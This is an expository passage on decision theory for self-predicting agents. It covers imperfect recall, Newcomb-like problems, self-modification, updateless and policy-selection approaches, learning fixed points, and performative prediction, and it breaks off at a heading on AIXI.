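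Researchers who study games with forgetful players call such fixed points "CDT equilibria". *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) equates them with the points where no small change of policy gives a first-order gain. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that every game of this kind has at least one, but warns that first-order estimates can be unreasonable for large changes. For example, the slope of V at p = 0 is −6, so the estimated value of switching entirely to L is 3 − 6 = −3, even though the true value is 4 and no outcome in the game is worth less than 0.

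Settling for a fixed point still has a practical advantage, because ordinary optimisation methods are much better suited to finding CDT equilibria than to finding the best policy. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given value, or whether all policies fall short of it by some margin, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

An evidential agent does better in the laboratory. If the volunteer changes her probability of L, she assumes it changes at both awakenings, so she compares values of V(p) directly and chooses L. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that evidential equilibria are exactly the best policies when the agent has only one kind of situation to recognise. But if the first awakening is in a red room and the second is in a blue one, the volunteer can tell them apart, and evidential and causal equilibria coincide. Pressing R in both rooms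 is then a fixed point for both theories, because this version of EDT holds the policy for the other room fixed. The evidential volunteer would move away from this fixed point only if she also took her choice in the red room as evidence about her choice in the blue one.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a similar problem in 1997. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues at each exit with probability q, his ex ante value is

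V(q) = 4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted this policy and now reaches an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of his visits to exits are to the first and 2/5 are to the second. If he uses these as his probabilities, leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, it is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will follow his policy at the second. On average, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving and continuing are worth the same, so q = 2/3 is a fixed point, and it is the only one.

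The driver here weights each situation by the expected number of times he will be in it, a rule called "generalised thirding". The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the first waking during the second. On waking, a "thirder" gives heads a probability of 1/3 and a "halfer" 1/2.

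Other weights lead the driver away from the best policy. If he always thinks the two exits equally likely, his fixed point is q = 1/3, which is worth only 1. A halfer keeps the probability of each whole trip unchanged and divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. As a causal agent, he would settle on a q of about 0.743, worth about 1.316.

The right weights also depend on what the driver thinks he is choosing. Suppose he keeps the thirder's 3/5 and 2/5 but treats his present decision as fixing q at both exits. His policy of 2/3 still looks worth 1.6, but 1/3 looks worth 1.8, so he wants to abandon the plan he made at home. He wrongly counts the second exit twice, once as where he may be now and once as where he will go from the first. An evidential driver therefore needs the halfer's weights, which cancel the double counting and bring him back to 2/3. *The Computational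 Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving.

Simple bets give some independent support for the thirder's weights. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is offered, at each awakening, a bet that wins 2 if the coin landed tails and loses 3 if it landed heads. Always accepting is worth 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 3 = 0.5 ex ante, since she wins twice after tails. A causal thirder values each bet at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 and accepts, but a causal halfer values it at −1/2 and refuses. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that causal thirders always maximise their ex ante payoff in games where payoffs from separate awakenings add up. He doubts that this settles what she should believe, because a strange choice in such a game may have causes unrelated to her beliefs.

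### Why the best policy is a fixed point

The driver's payoffs don't add up in this way, because the value of continuing at one exit depends on what he does at the other, but a more general theorem covers his case. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved that, for an agent with no memory of its earlier acts, every policy with the highest ex ante value is a fixed point of CDT with thirder weights. The agent may observe different things on different occasions, but its act can depend only on what it observes at the time, and the expected number of acts must be finite. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of this result. According to *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry expressed it by saying that every "planning-optimal" strategy is also "action-optimal".

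The proof compares a small change of policy with a single choice. Suppose that, whenever the agent makes a certain observation, it shifts a small probability ε from act b to act a. To first order, its ex ante value changes by

ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)],

where the sum runs over the situations s in which it makes that observation, N(s) is the expected number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the value of doing a in s and following the policy afterwards. The thirder's weights are the numbers N(s) divided by their total. A causal agent with these weights therefore compares a with b using the same sum, apart from a constant factor. If a policy sometimes used b where a looked better, a small shift towards a would raise its ex ante value, so it could not have been the best.

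For the driver, the sum is 1 × (4 − 3q) + q × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6q, which is the slope of V.

The converse fails because the sum only measures small changes. The volunteer's fixed points at 0 and 3/7 both pass the test. A driver can get stuck in the same way if leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If he always leaves, he knows he is at the first exit and expects that if he continued, he would leave at the next one and get 0. So he leaves and gets 1, although always continuing would get him 2.

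### Newcomb's problem and the agent inside the prediction

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that takes one box with probability p has an ex ante value of

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

pounds. The slope is 999,000, made up of 1,000,000 from the prediction and −1,000 from the act itself. The plain causal map counts only the second part, so its one fixed point is taking both boxes, and the best policy is not a fixed point at all. This doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem, which applies when everything that depends on the policy is one of the agent's own acts and has a weight. An agent that is sure it is standing in front of the real boxes gives the prediction no weight.

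If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent should arguably give some weight to the possibility that it is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real gains £499,500 on average by taking one box rather than two, even by causal standards. If the predictor instead tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails, and fills the box at random after heads, it is right 75% of the time. A thirder then gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation and still gains about £332,667 on average from taking one box. This reasoning assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. If it cared only about what happened to itself, it would have no reason to leave the £1,000.

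Other kinds of dependence are harder to model as simulations. In another of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

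1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora might produce this pattern by simulating Dorothea three times and following the majority's act five times in six. She would run six simulations over two awakenings, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of them. Dorothea's fixed points are then p = 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88, which are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 to her. The middle one is again the worst policy, and the last is the best.

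Cooper and colleagues also give a method that needs no simulations. It weights each part of the world by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. For the 75% predictor, the agent can give equal weight to making the choice and to being the prediction. In the second role, it treats taking one box as raising the chance of the million from 0.25 to 0.75. One-boxing then gains £249,500 over two-boxing. They prove that whenever the world's dependence on the policy is differentiable (smooth enough to have a slope everywhere), the fixed points are exactly the policies from which no small change brings a first-order gain, so the best policy is always among them.

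If the dependence can jump, no reasonable weights work in every case. Roughly, weights are reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise. Even in the smooth case, infinitely many sets of weights give the same fixed points. The result therefore seems stronger as a proof that causal reasoning and the best policy are compatible than as a reason to believe that one might be a prediction.

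### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Letting an agent edit its own program is a direct test of its reflective consistency. For a causal agent in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on timing, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Suppose the agent learns on Monday that a perfect predictor will read its program on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday it would pay up to £999,000 to turn itself into a one-boxer, but on Wednesday it would refuse the same change.

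On Monday, CDT prefers a replacement that takes one box from predictors who read the program after the change and both boxes from those who read it earlier, because one-boxing has a causal benefit only against the later readers. Soares and Fallenstein use a case of blackmail to show that this policy can lead to large losses.

Suppose a researcher steals an agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he is cautious and will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent learns of the theft and can rewrite itself so that it never pays. If the agent would make this change, the researcher can work that out from the stolen program and won't release the virus. But a causal agent regards his conclusions about its old program as beyond its control, so it thinks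 the change would only remove its option to pay $100 million instead of losing $150 million. It therefore declines, and on one way of modelling the causes it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

Evidential agents also have reasons to rewrite themselves. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent stands to lose $150 million if a company it has invested in suffers a scandal, which has a probability of 0.4%. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He writes to ask for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. Before it arrives, the agent can compare the policies. Paying costs an average of

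0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

million dollars, while refusing costs 0.004 × 150, or 0.6 million. An evidential agent that foresaw the letter would therefore rewrite itself to refuse.

### Choosing before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is designed to remove the reason for rewriting. First, the agent uses the beliefs it had before its observations to choose a complete policy, which it then follows. Second, it treats its choice as determining the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's calculations. The first change is enough for the agent to refuse ordinary blackmail, but the second is needed when the blackmailer studied its program long ago. An updateless agent facing Newcomb's problem takes one box whether it considers it on Monday or on Wednesday.

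There is an argument that such an agent would keep its own way of deciding. Any program it might install would carry out some policy, and if the agent already follows the policy with the highest ex ante value, no replacement program can have a higher value. The argument assumes that the world responds only to the policy and not to how the agent arrives at it. A prize for self-modification would break this assumption, and almost any agent would accept a large enough one.

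A drawback of UDT is that the agent sometimes takes an action it can see will leave it worse off. Suppose the blackmailer always releases his virus against agents that would pay, but also releases it by mistake against a share e of those that would refuse. Refusing costs an average of 150e million dollars and paying costs 100 million, so refusing is the better policy if e is below 2/3. An unlucky agent that refuses after the virus is released loses $50 million more than it would have lost by paying. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, accepts this consequence for a policy-based version of CDT. He admits that refusing to condition on what one has observed is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent has to give reliable assurances to others.

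The second change is also hard to state precisely, because it requires valuing outputs that the agent's algorithm does not produce, which raises the same problem as valuing acts the agent does not take. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of how to do this.

### Endorsing an inferior policy

An agent can pass the rewriting test and still follow a poor policy, because the result depends on which changes it can make. Suppose the volunteer who always presses R can edit her habits when she wakes, but the laboratory restores the old ones before the next awakening. Changing to L now would produce a mismatch and lower her payoff from 3 to 0, so she keeps the habit at both awakenings. If she could make one change before falling asleep and have it last the whole night, she would change to L and get 4.

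The 4-or-3 problem works the same way. An agent that expects B would switch to expecting A if the forecaster had not yet read its expectations, but once he has forecast B, switching would lower its payoff by 3. An agent can also keep its policy because it is allowed to make only small changes. If the volunteer could raise her probability of L by at most one half in a single night, she would reject every such increase from p = 0, because each would lower the ex ante value.

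False beliefs can have the same effect. In the 5-and-10 problem, even an updateless agent would approve of its own program for taking the $5 if it were convinced that the $10 note is worthless, because it would then assign that policy the highest ex ante value. So an agent's approval of its own program is informative only if the agent considered the right alternatives and had sound beliefs about them.

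### How much to know before choosing

A real agent can't compare every policy using perfect beliefs. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a practical substitute based on a logical inductor, the algorithm described earlier whose prices for mathematical claims improve as it runs. The agent runs the inductor for a short time f(n) and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at a much later time n and returns an act. The agent chooses the policy p with the highest value of

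E[U | the agent uses p],

where E is the expected value according to the early beliefs. It also occasionally picks a policy at random, so that it learns what different policies bring.

The delay matters when an agent can compute more than its predictor. Suppose the agent has a million steps of computation and the predictor in Newcomb's problem has a thousand, so the agent can work out the prediction. If it does this before choosing, taking both boxes looks better whatever the prediction is. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Now let f(n) be the base-2 logarithm of n, so that the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps. The agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but the predictor has time to retrace those 20 steps. The agent can therefore expect the opaque box to be full if its policy is to take only that box and empty if its policy is to take both, so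 it chooses to take only the opaque box.

Twenty steps are far too few for sensible beliefs, and Demski's results concern the limit as n grows. The main difficulty is choosing f. Suppose a reliable predictor asks the agent for £100 because a remote digit of π is odd. He explains that if the digit had been even, he would have paid the agent £10,000, provided he expected it to pay in the odd case. To an agent that gives each case a probability of 1/2, the policy of paying is worth £4,950. An agent using policy selection pays if the digit is too hard to compute by time f(n), but one that already knows the digit is odd sees only a loss of £100. With a more slowly growing f, the agent pays in more such cases, but its beliefs when it chooses a policy are worse.

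Sometimes an agent must choose its policy while knowing almost nothing. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. The agent will see a reason to plant flowers only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. If its starting axioms describe the agent itself, it knows from the beginning that it exists, and the method fails.

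Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. A reader suggested that the agent use still earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but they also make more depend on a very ignorant first stage. He considers the general problem unsolvable. Overly crude beliefs and the inability to ignore a fact come from learning too little and too much, respectively, so an agent could be certain of stopping at the right point only if it already knew which facts it should learn. Soto seems right that no choice of f suits every problem, though one may still work well in the problems an agent is likely to meet.

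Whether such an agent would keep its policy is also only partly settled. Demski expects that some consistency result holds, because a policy that would otherwise install an equally fast replacement could use the inductor to predict what the replacement would do, and do that. But the agent is then committed to whatever it chose at time f(n). The method doesn't explain how the agent could keep thinking about which policy is best and remain reflectively consistent.

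### Correlations that no one can check

An agent that chooses a policy for its effect on other agents needs a belief about how their behaviour varies with its own. Soto argues that such beliefs depend on the agent's starting point in a way that evidence may never correct.

Suppose two agents each face a stranger in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 3 and cooperating alone 0. Both think the stranger will cooperate with probability 0.3 if they defect. The first agent thinks this probability is 0.9 if it cooperates, and the second puts it at 0.7. The first agent values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.6, so it cooperates. The second values cooperating at 1.4 and defecting at 1.6, so it defects. As long as the second agent keeps defecting, its observations directly test only the 0.3, which both agents already agree on,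 and not the 0.7.

This goes beyond ordinary ignorance about the other player. When an agent asks what a complicated program would do if its own program cooperated, the agent will actually produce only one of its possible outputs. Mathematics determines what the other program does given that output, but in Soto's view it doesn't determine what the program would do given the others. The agent has to rely on rules of thumb that have worked on other questions. Two agents may agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still have rules that give different answers here. Each could then reflect on its policy, judge it the best by its own standards, and keep it.

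Talking may not help, because each agent must still use its own rules to judge what the other's words imply about how the other will behave. The agents could pool their rules and keep those that predict best on questions with known answers, but they would have to trust that these rules also work on questions nobody can check.

Soto is nevertheless mildly optimistic. An agent uses the same rules for the outputs that turn out to be real and for those that don't, so evidence about the first kind also shapes its beliefs about the second. He estimates a 20% probability that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason, assuming that coordination is their only goal.

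## Learning from experience which fixed points are available

FixDT and policy selection both need beliefs about how the world would respond to self-predictions or policies the agent does not adopt. An agent learning this from experience never sees the response map f. It holds one self-prediction at a time and observes an act, not a probability. In *FixDT*, Demski points out that the problem would be easy if the agent could try each self-prediction and see the probability that f returns, since it would only have to fit a curve to the data. But a consistent agent holds only self-predictions that it takes to be fixed points. An agent that has been certain of B in the 4-or-3 problem for a thousand days has a thousand observations of what happens at p = 0 and none of what happens at p = 1.

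### A rival hypothesis that experience never removes

Suppose a motor reads the agent's probability x that it will switch on, and responds according to the cube-root map from earlier,

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1).

Its fixed points at 0 and 1 attract, and the one at 1/2 repels. The agent wants the motor on. It gives weight 1/2 to this true map and weight 1/2 to a rival hypothesis that sends x to x/2, dragging every self-prediction halfway to 0. Its overall map is the average of the two,

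m(x) = f(x)/2 + x/4.

This map sends 1 to 0.75, so certainty that the motor will switch on is no longer a fixed point. To find the points that remain, write c for ∛(2x − 1). The equation x = m(x) then becomes

(c + 1)(3c² − 3c + 1) = 0.

The second factor is never zero, so c must be −1, and the only fixed point is x = 0.

The agent therefore expects the motor to stay off, and it stays off. Both hypotheses gave this outcome probability 1, so their weights remain equal however long the agent watches. This happens even though the truth is among the hypotheses from the start, which is usually the easiest case for learning. Demski compares the rival hypothesis to a trader who blocks an act in a decision market and gets his stake back. Demski suggests that Oesterheld and colleagues' auction may be the best remedy for such traders, but has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

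The agent's starting weights determine which fixed points it can choose. If the rival's weight is above 0.4, the only fixed point is 0. If it is 0.1, the agent can also choose a self-prediction of about 0.92. The motor then switches on 97% of the time, as the true map predicts, whereas the rival predicts 46%. A single success cuts the rival's weight to about 0.05, and the best fixed point moves closer to 1. So the agent can learn that the good fixed point exists, but only if it starts with enough weight on the true map to choose a self-prediction near that point.

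The agent could expose this rival by deliberately holding a slightly wrong self-prediction. At x = 0.01, the true map gives 0.0034 and the rival gives 0.005, a difference that would show up in a long record. But a slightly wrong self-prediction would not expose a rival that returns the smaller of f(x) and x/2. That rival agrees with the true map up to x ≈ 0.38, and with equal weights it still leaves 0 as the only fixed point. To expose it, the agent would have to hold a self-prediction above 0.38, which it thinks is far too high.

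### Why attracting fixed points are easier to learn

Suppose the agent's hypotheses together put its self-prediction x at 0.9. Under the true map, the motor then switches on 96% of the time. Hypotheses that were pushing x up score better than those pushing it down, so they gain weight and move x closer to 1. Near the repelling point at 1/2, hypotheses that pull x back towards that point lose weight. At x = 0.51, for example, the motor switches on 64% of the time. Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, and presents this as a sketch rather than a proof.

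Suppose a simple learner predicts that it will choose A with probability equal to the share of past occasions on which it did. Mathematicians study this process as an urn to which someone keeps adding balls of two colours, with odds that depend on the current mixture. According to a theorem in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026), if the response map is smooth, the share converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the map's slope is at most 1. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) adds that the share has a positive probability of converging to each stable fixed point.

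In the earlier bank example, the slope is above 1 at the fixed point 0.6 but not at 0.1 or 0.9. A newspaper that always published the past frequency of runs would therefore settle at 0.1 or 0.9, depending partly on luck in the first few rounds, and never at 0.6. The theorem does not cover the cube-root map, which is infinitely steep at 1/2. It does allow slopes far below −1, because each new outcome changes a long record only slightly, like the small steps described earlier.

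The best fixed point may repel nearby predictions. In Demski's news network example, about 5% more bank runs happen than the network forecasts. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both fixed points. But if the network starts with a forecast of 1% and keeps correcting it to match what happened, the forecast reaches 100% after 95 corrections.

The wiring of a motor can cause the same problem. If we replace the cube root in f with a cube and let the motor choose between A and B in the 4-or-3 problem, the fixed point at 1, where the agent earns 4, becomes repelling. At x = 0.99, the motor performs A only 97% of the time, so the agent's record lowers x. It settles at 1/2, where the agent earns 2.5 on average.

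### Finding out what one controls

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, gave a more hopeful example in a review of FixDT. An agent observes two systems, each in one of two positions at every step. It believes that it controls one and that the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which.

Let the systems be a left lamp and a right lamp, each on or off. Let h be the history so far, and let q(i | h) and q(j | h) be the agent's probabilities that the left lamp will next be in position i and the right lamp in position j. Hypothesis α is that the agent controls the left lamp, and hypothesis β is that it controls the right. They give the next pair of positions these probabilities:

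α(i, j | h) = 1/2 × f(q(i | h))

β(i, j | h) = 1/2 × f(q(j | h))

Here f is the cube-root map, and the factor 1/2 comes from the lamp that behaves like a fair coin. The agent starts with equal weight on α and β, so the weight of each hypothesis at any time is proportional to the probability it assigns to the whole history up to then.

If α has weight w, the agent's probability x that the left lamp will be on must satisfy

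x = w × f(x) + (1 − w)/2.

The solutions are 1/2 and 1/2 × (1 ± w^(3/2)). Suppose the agent wants both lamps on, so it takes the solution with the plus sign. At the start w is 1/2, so the agent gives each lamp a 0.68 probability of being on. If it really controls the left lamp, that lamp comes on with probability 0.85 and the right one with probability 0.5.

Now suppose the left lamp comes on and the right one stays off. Hypothesis α gave this outcome a probability of 0.43 and β gave it 0.07, so the weight shifts strongly to α. The agent becomes more confident about the left lamp and starts to treat the right one as a coin:

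| Times the agent has seen "left on, right off" | Weight of α | Probability of left on | Probability of right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

If the agent controls the right lamp instead, the history favours β in the same way. The agent can therefore learn from the history which part of the world depends on its beliefs, without being told.

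The example depends on attracting fixed points. Assigning each lamp a probability of 1/2 is also a fixed point, but both hypotheses then predict two fair coin flips, so the agent learns nothing. With a cube in place of the cube root, assigning 1/2 to each is the only fixed point as long as the agent has any doubt about which lamp it controls.

Kosoy says she doesn't understand what is so bad about limiting an agent to attracting fixed points. When the agent's designer can choose how the motors work, the agent seems to lose little, because a sensible designer will make the useful positions attracting fixed points. The agent loses more when the response comes from other people. The news network can't change how its viewers respond, and the fixed point it wants is repelling.

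Restricting the agent to attracting fixed points doesn't solve the problem of the rival hypothesis either, because 0 and 1 both attract under the true map and the agent still can't get from 0 to 1. Kosoy's agent succeeds because α and β disagree at the fixed point it chooses, so each step tests them. Demski's rival hypothesis leaves the agent only a fixed point where the hypothesis agrees with the truth, so the agent can't test it there. Kosoy's example shows that learning is possible with a suitable set of hypotheses, but a general theorem would need to specify which sets are suitable.

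### Learning the value of each act

Many learning programs have no hypotheses about self-predictions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards that follow its acts. A "value-based" learner estimates the reward of each act in each situation, adjusts these estimates as rewards arrive, and increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied how such learners behave when rewards depend on the policy as well as the act.

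The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial may show that careful driving is well worth the extra time. But if the cars then always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

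Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the act it rates highest. If some other act were better under the final policy, the learner would come to rate that act higher and leave that policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can hold 10 and the transparent box holds 5. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both. It then earns 5, although a policy of always taking one box would earn 10. Exploring more thoroughly makes the learner worse off in this problem, because a learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box when it no longer finds out that taking both would earn more under its present policy.

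In the 4-or-3 problem, a learner that favours B and takes A only to explore finds that A pays almost nothing, so it keeps favouring B. But if it takes A 90% of the time and the forecaster knows these odds, A pays 3.6 on average, and the learner keeps favouring A. Its initial estimates can therefore determine whether it ends up with the better policy, even though it keeps trying both acts.

### When the learner never settles

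Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but Bell and colleagues show that a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus without a travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always has a favourite city, and visits the other only to explore, cannot settle on that policy. It keeps changing its favourite, and Death, who knows its policy, is nearly always waiting in the favoured city. As exploration fades, the learner's average reward approaches 0, whereas an even mixture would average 5. Its visits may still divide equally between the two cities in the long run, so a record of its choices could look like the fixed point even though it never randomised evenly on any day.

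Other learners choose each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and become less random over time. Bell and colleagues simulated one such learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which the man gets 5 rather than 0 if Death finds him in Aleppo. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

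Even this doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which choosing all three equally often is the only ratifiable policy, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that learners of this kind almost surely never settle. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In simulations, learners with a favourite move kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer.

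### Learning the value of a policy

One way to avoid these failures is to estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies usually find that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In the 4-or-3 problem, a learner might try "always A" for a month and "always B" for a month, then compare the two averages, 4 and 3.

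This comparison works only if the forecaster reacts quickly. If he predicts from the agent's behaviour over the past ten years, a month of choosing A earns nothing, and the learner wrongly concludes that B is the better policy. The same problem affects the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, whose agents generally act in line with evidential decision theory in Newcomb-like problems. If the forecaster can foresee which hypothesis will win today's auction, a hypothesis that recommends A receives 4 when the agent tests it. If he predicts only from past habits, it receives 0, and the agent has grounds to reject it.

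More recently, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy helped develop for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possible evaluations and chooses the policy whose worst evaluation is best. Each evaluation has the form

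λ × E[reward] + b,

where E is an expected value, λ is a weight, and b stores the value of possibilities that the agent has since ruled out. For example, suppose a fair coin lands tails, and the agent's policy would have earned 10 after heads. Before any rescaling, the agent then carries forward b = 5. Keeping this term makes its later choices agree with the policy it preferred before it looked.

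Aryal and colleagues call their program a proof of concept. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and it has a built-in world model that describes the type of environment it is in. The program therefore shows how an agent can choose well once it represents the effect of its policy, but it shows less about how an agent could discover that effect unaided.

### Retraining on data that the forecasts have changed

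Statisticians meet the same feedback when a forecast changes what it forecasts. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data its use produces. Retraining on those data gives the same model, so stable models are fixed points of retraining.

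Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point:

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model varies. For a newspaper that publishes one probability and is penalized by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response map. The condition then means the map is a contraction. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

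Economists have a similar condition for people who learn to forecast prices that depend on their own forecasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a market in which a rise of 1 in the average forecast changes the actual outcome by λ. Gradual learning converges if λ < 1, even at λ = −2, where using the latest outcome as the next forecast would overshoot further each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) notes that when there are several equilibria, the forecasting model people use can determine which ones they can learn. Likewise, in the motor example, the agent's set of hypotheses determined whether it could ever learn to expect the motor to be on.

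Several learners may each be stable alone but unstable together. According to *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), joint retraining converges to a unique equilibrium if the matrix of influences among the learners has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) below 1. Suppose each of two newspapers shifts its next forecast by 0.6 of any change in its own last forecast plus 0.5 of any change in the other's. Either newspaper's forecasts would converge if the other's stayed fixed. But if both start too high by the same amount, the error grows by 10% each round.

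Strong feedback also makes stable models hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since repeated halving still finds a stable prediction when the model is a single probability.

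Sometimes no stable model exists. In Wisconsin, public schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme version, a pupil graduates if the forecast is at most 1/2 and doesn't if it is higher. If the school retrains only on the latest result, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

If the school starts from a forecast of 0 and retrains on all its past results, its next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. No single forecast is stable, but a random choice among the past forecasts nearly is, meaning that no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the data this mixture produces. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove this for any "no-regret" learner, one whose average loss approaches that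 of the best fixed model in hindsight, without assuming anything about how people respond to the forecasts. The method can require putting many models into use, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce that number.

### A stable point that is the worst point

Retraining can converge and still make things worse. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models lie close to the best ones when the feedback is weak enough, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst available. Their example works like a hatmaker whose hats become more fashionable the more of them people see. He makes θ hats, measured in thousands from 0 to 1. The price is 0.75θ and his costs are θ²/2, so his profit is

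0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ².

He does best by making a full thousand hats, for a profit of 0.25. But suppose he takes last season's price as given and chooses the output that would have been most profitable at that price. At a price of 0.75 he makes 0.75 thousand hats. The price then falls to 0.5625, so he makes fewer the next season. Here ρ is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees convergence, and his output and profit both converge to zero.

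Every season the hatmaker corrects a real error, because his output was too high for the price he received, but he never learns that the price depends on his output. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the response first and then choosing the best model under that estimate. If the hatmaker tried outputs of 0.5 and 1 in two seasons, he would see prices of 0.375 and 0.75, and he could work out the rule from these if he knew that it was a straight line.

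A newspaper could learn its response map the same way, by publishing various forecasts and counting the bank runs that follow each one. But most of those forecasts would be wrong, and the newspaper would often know it. FixDT's epistemic constraint rules out this kind of experiment for an agent whose self-prediction is its own belief.

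## Building a self-predicting agent with a universal prior

The agent with two lamps could find out which one it controlled because Kosoy had given it two suitable hypotheses. An agent in an unfamiliar world may not be given suitable hypotheses. It could start from a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and use its experience to choose between them. But a self-predicting agent also needs a hypothesis that describes its own behaviour correctly, and an agent that makes full use of a universal prior may behave in ways that none of those programs can reproduce.

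### Why AIXI cannot predict another AIXI

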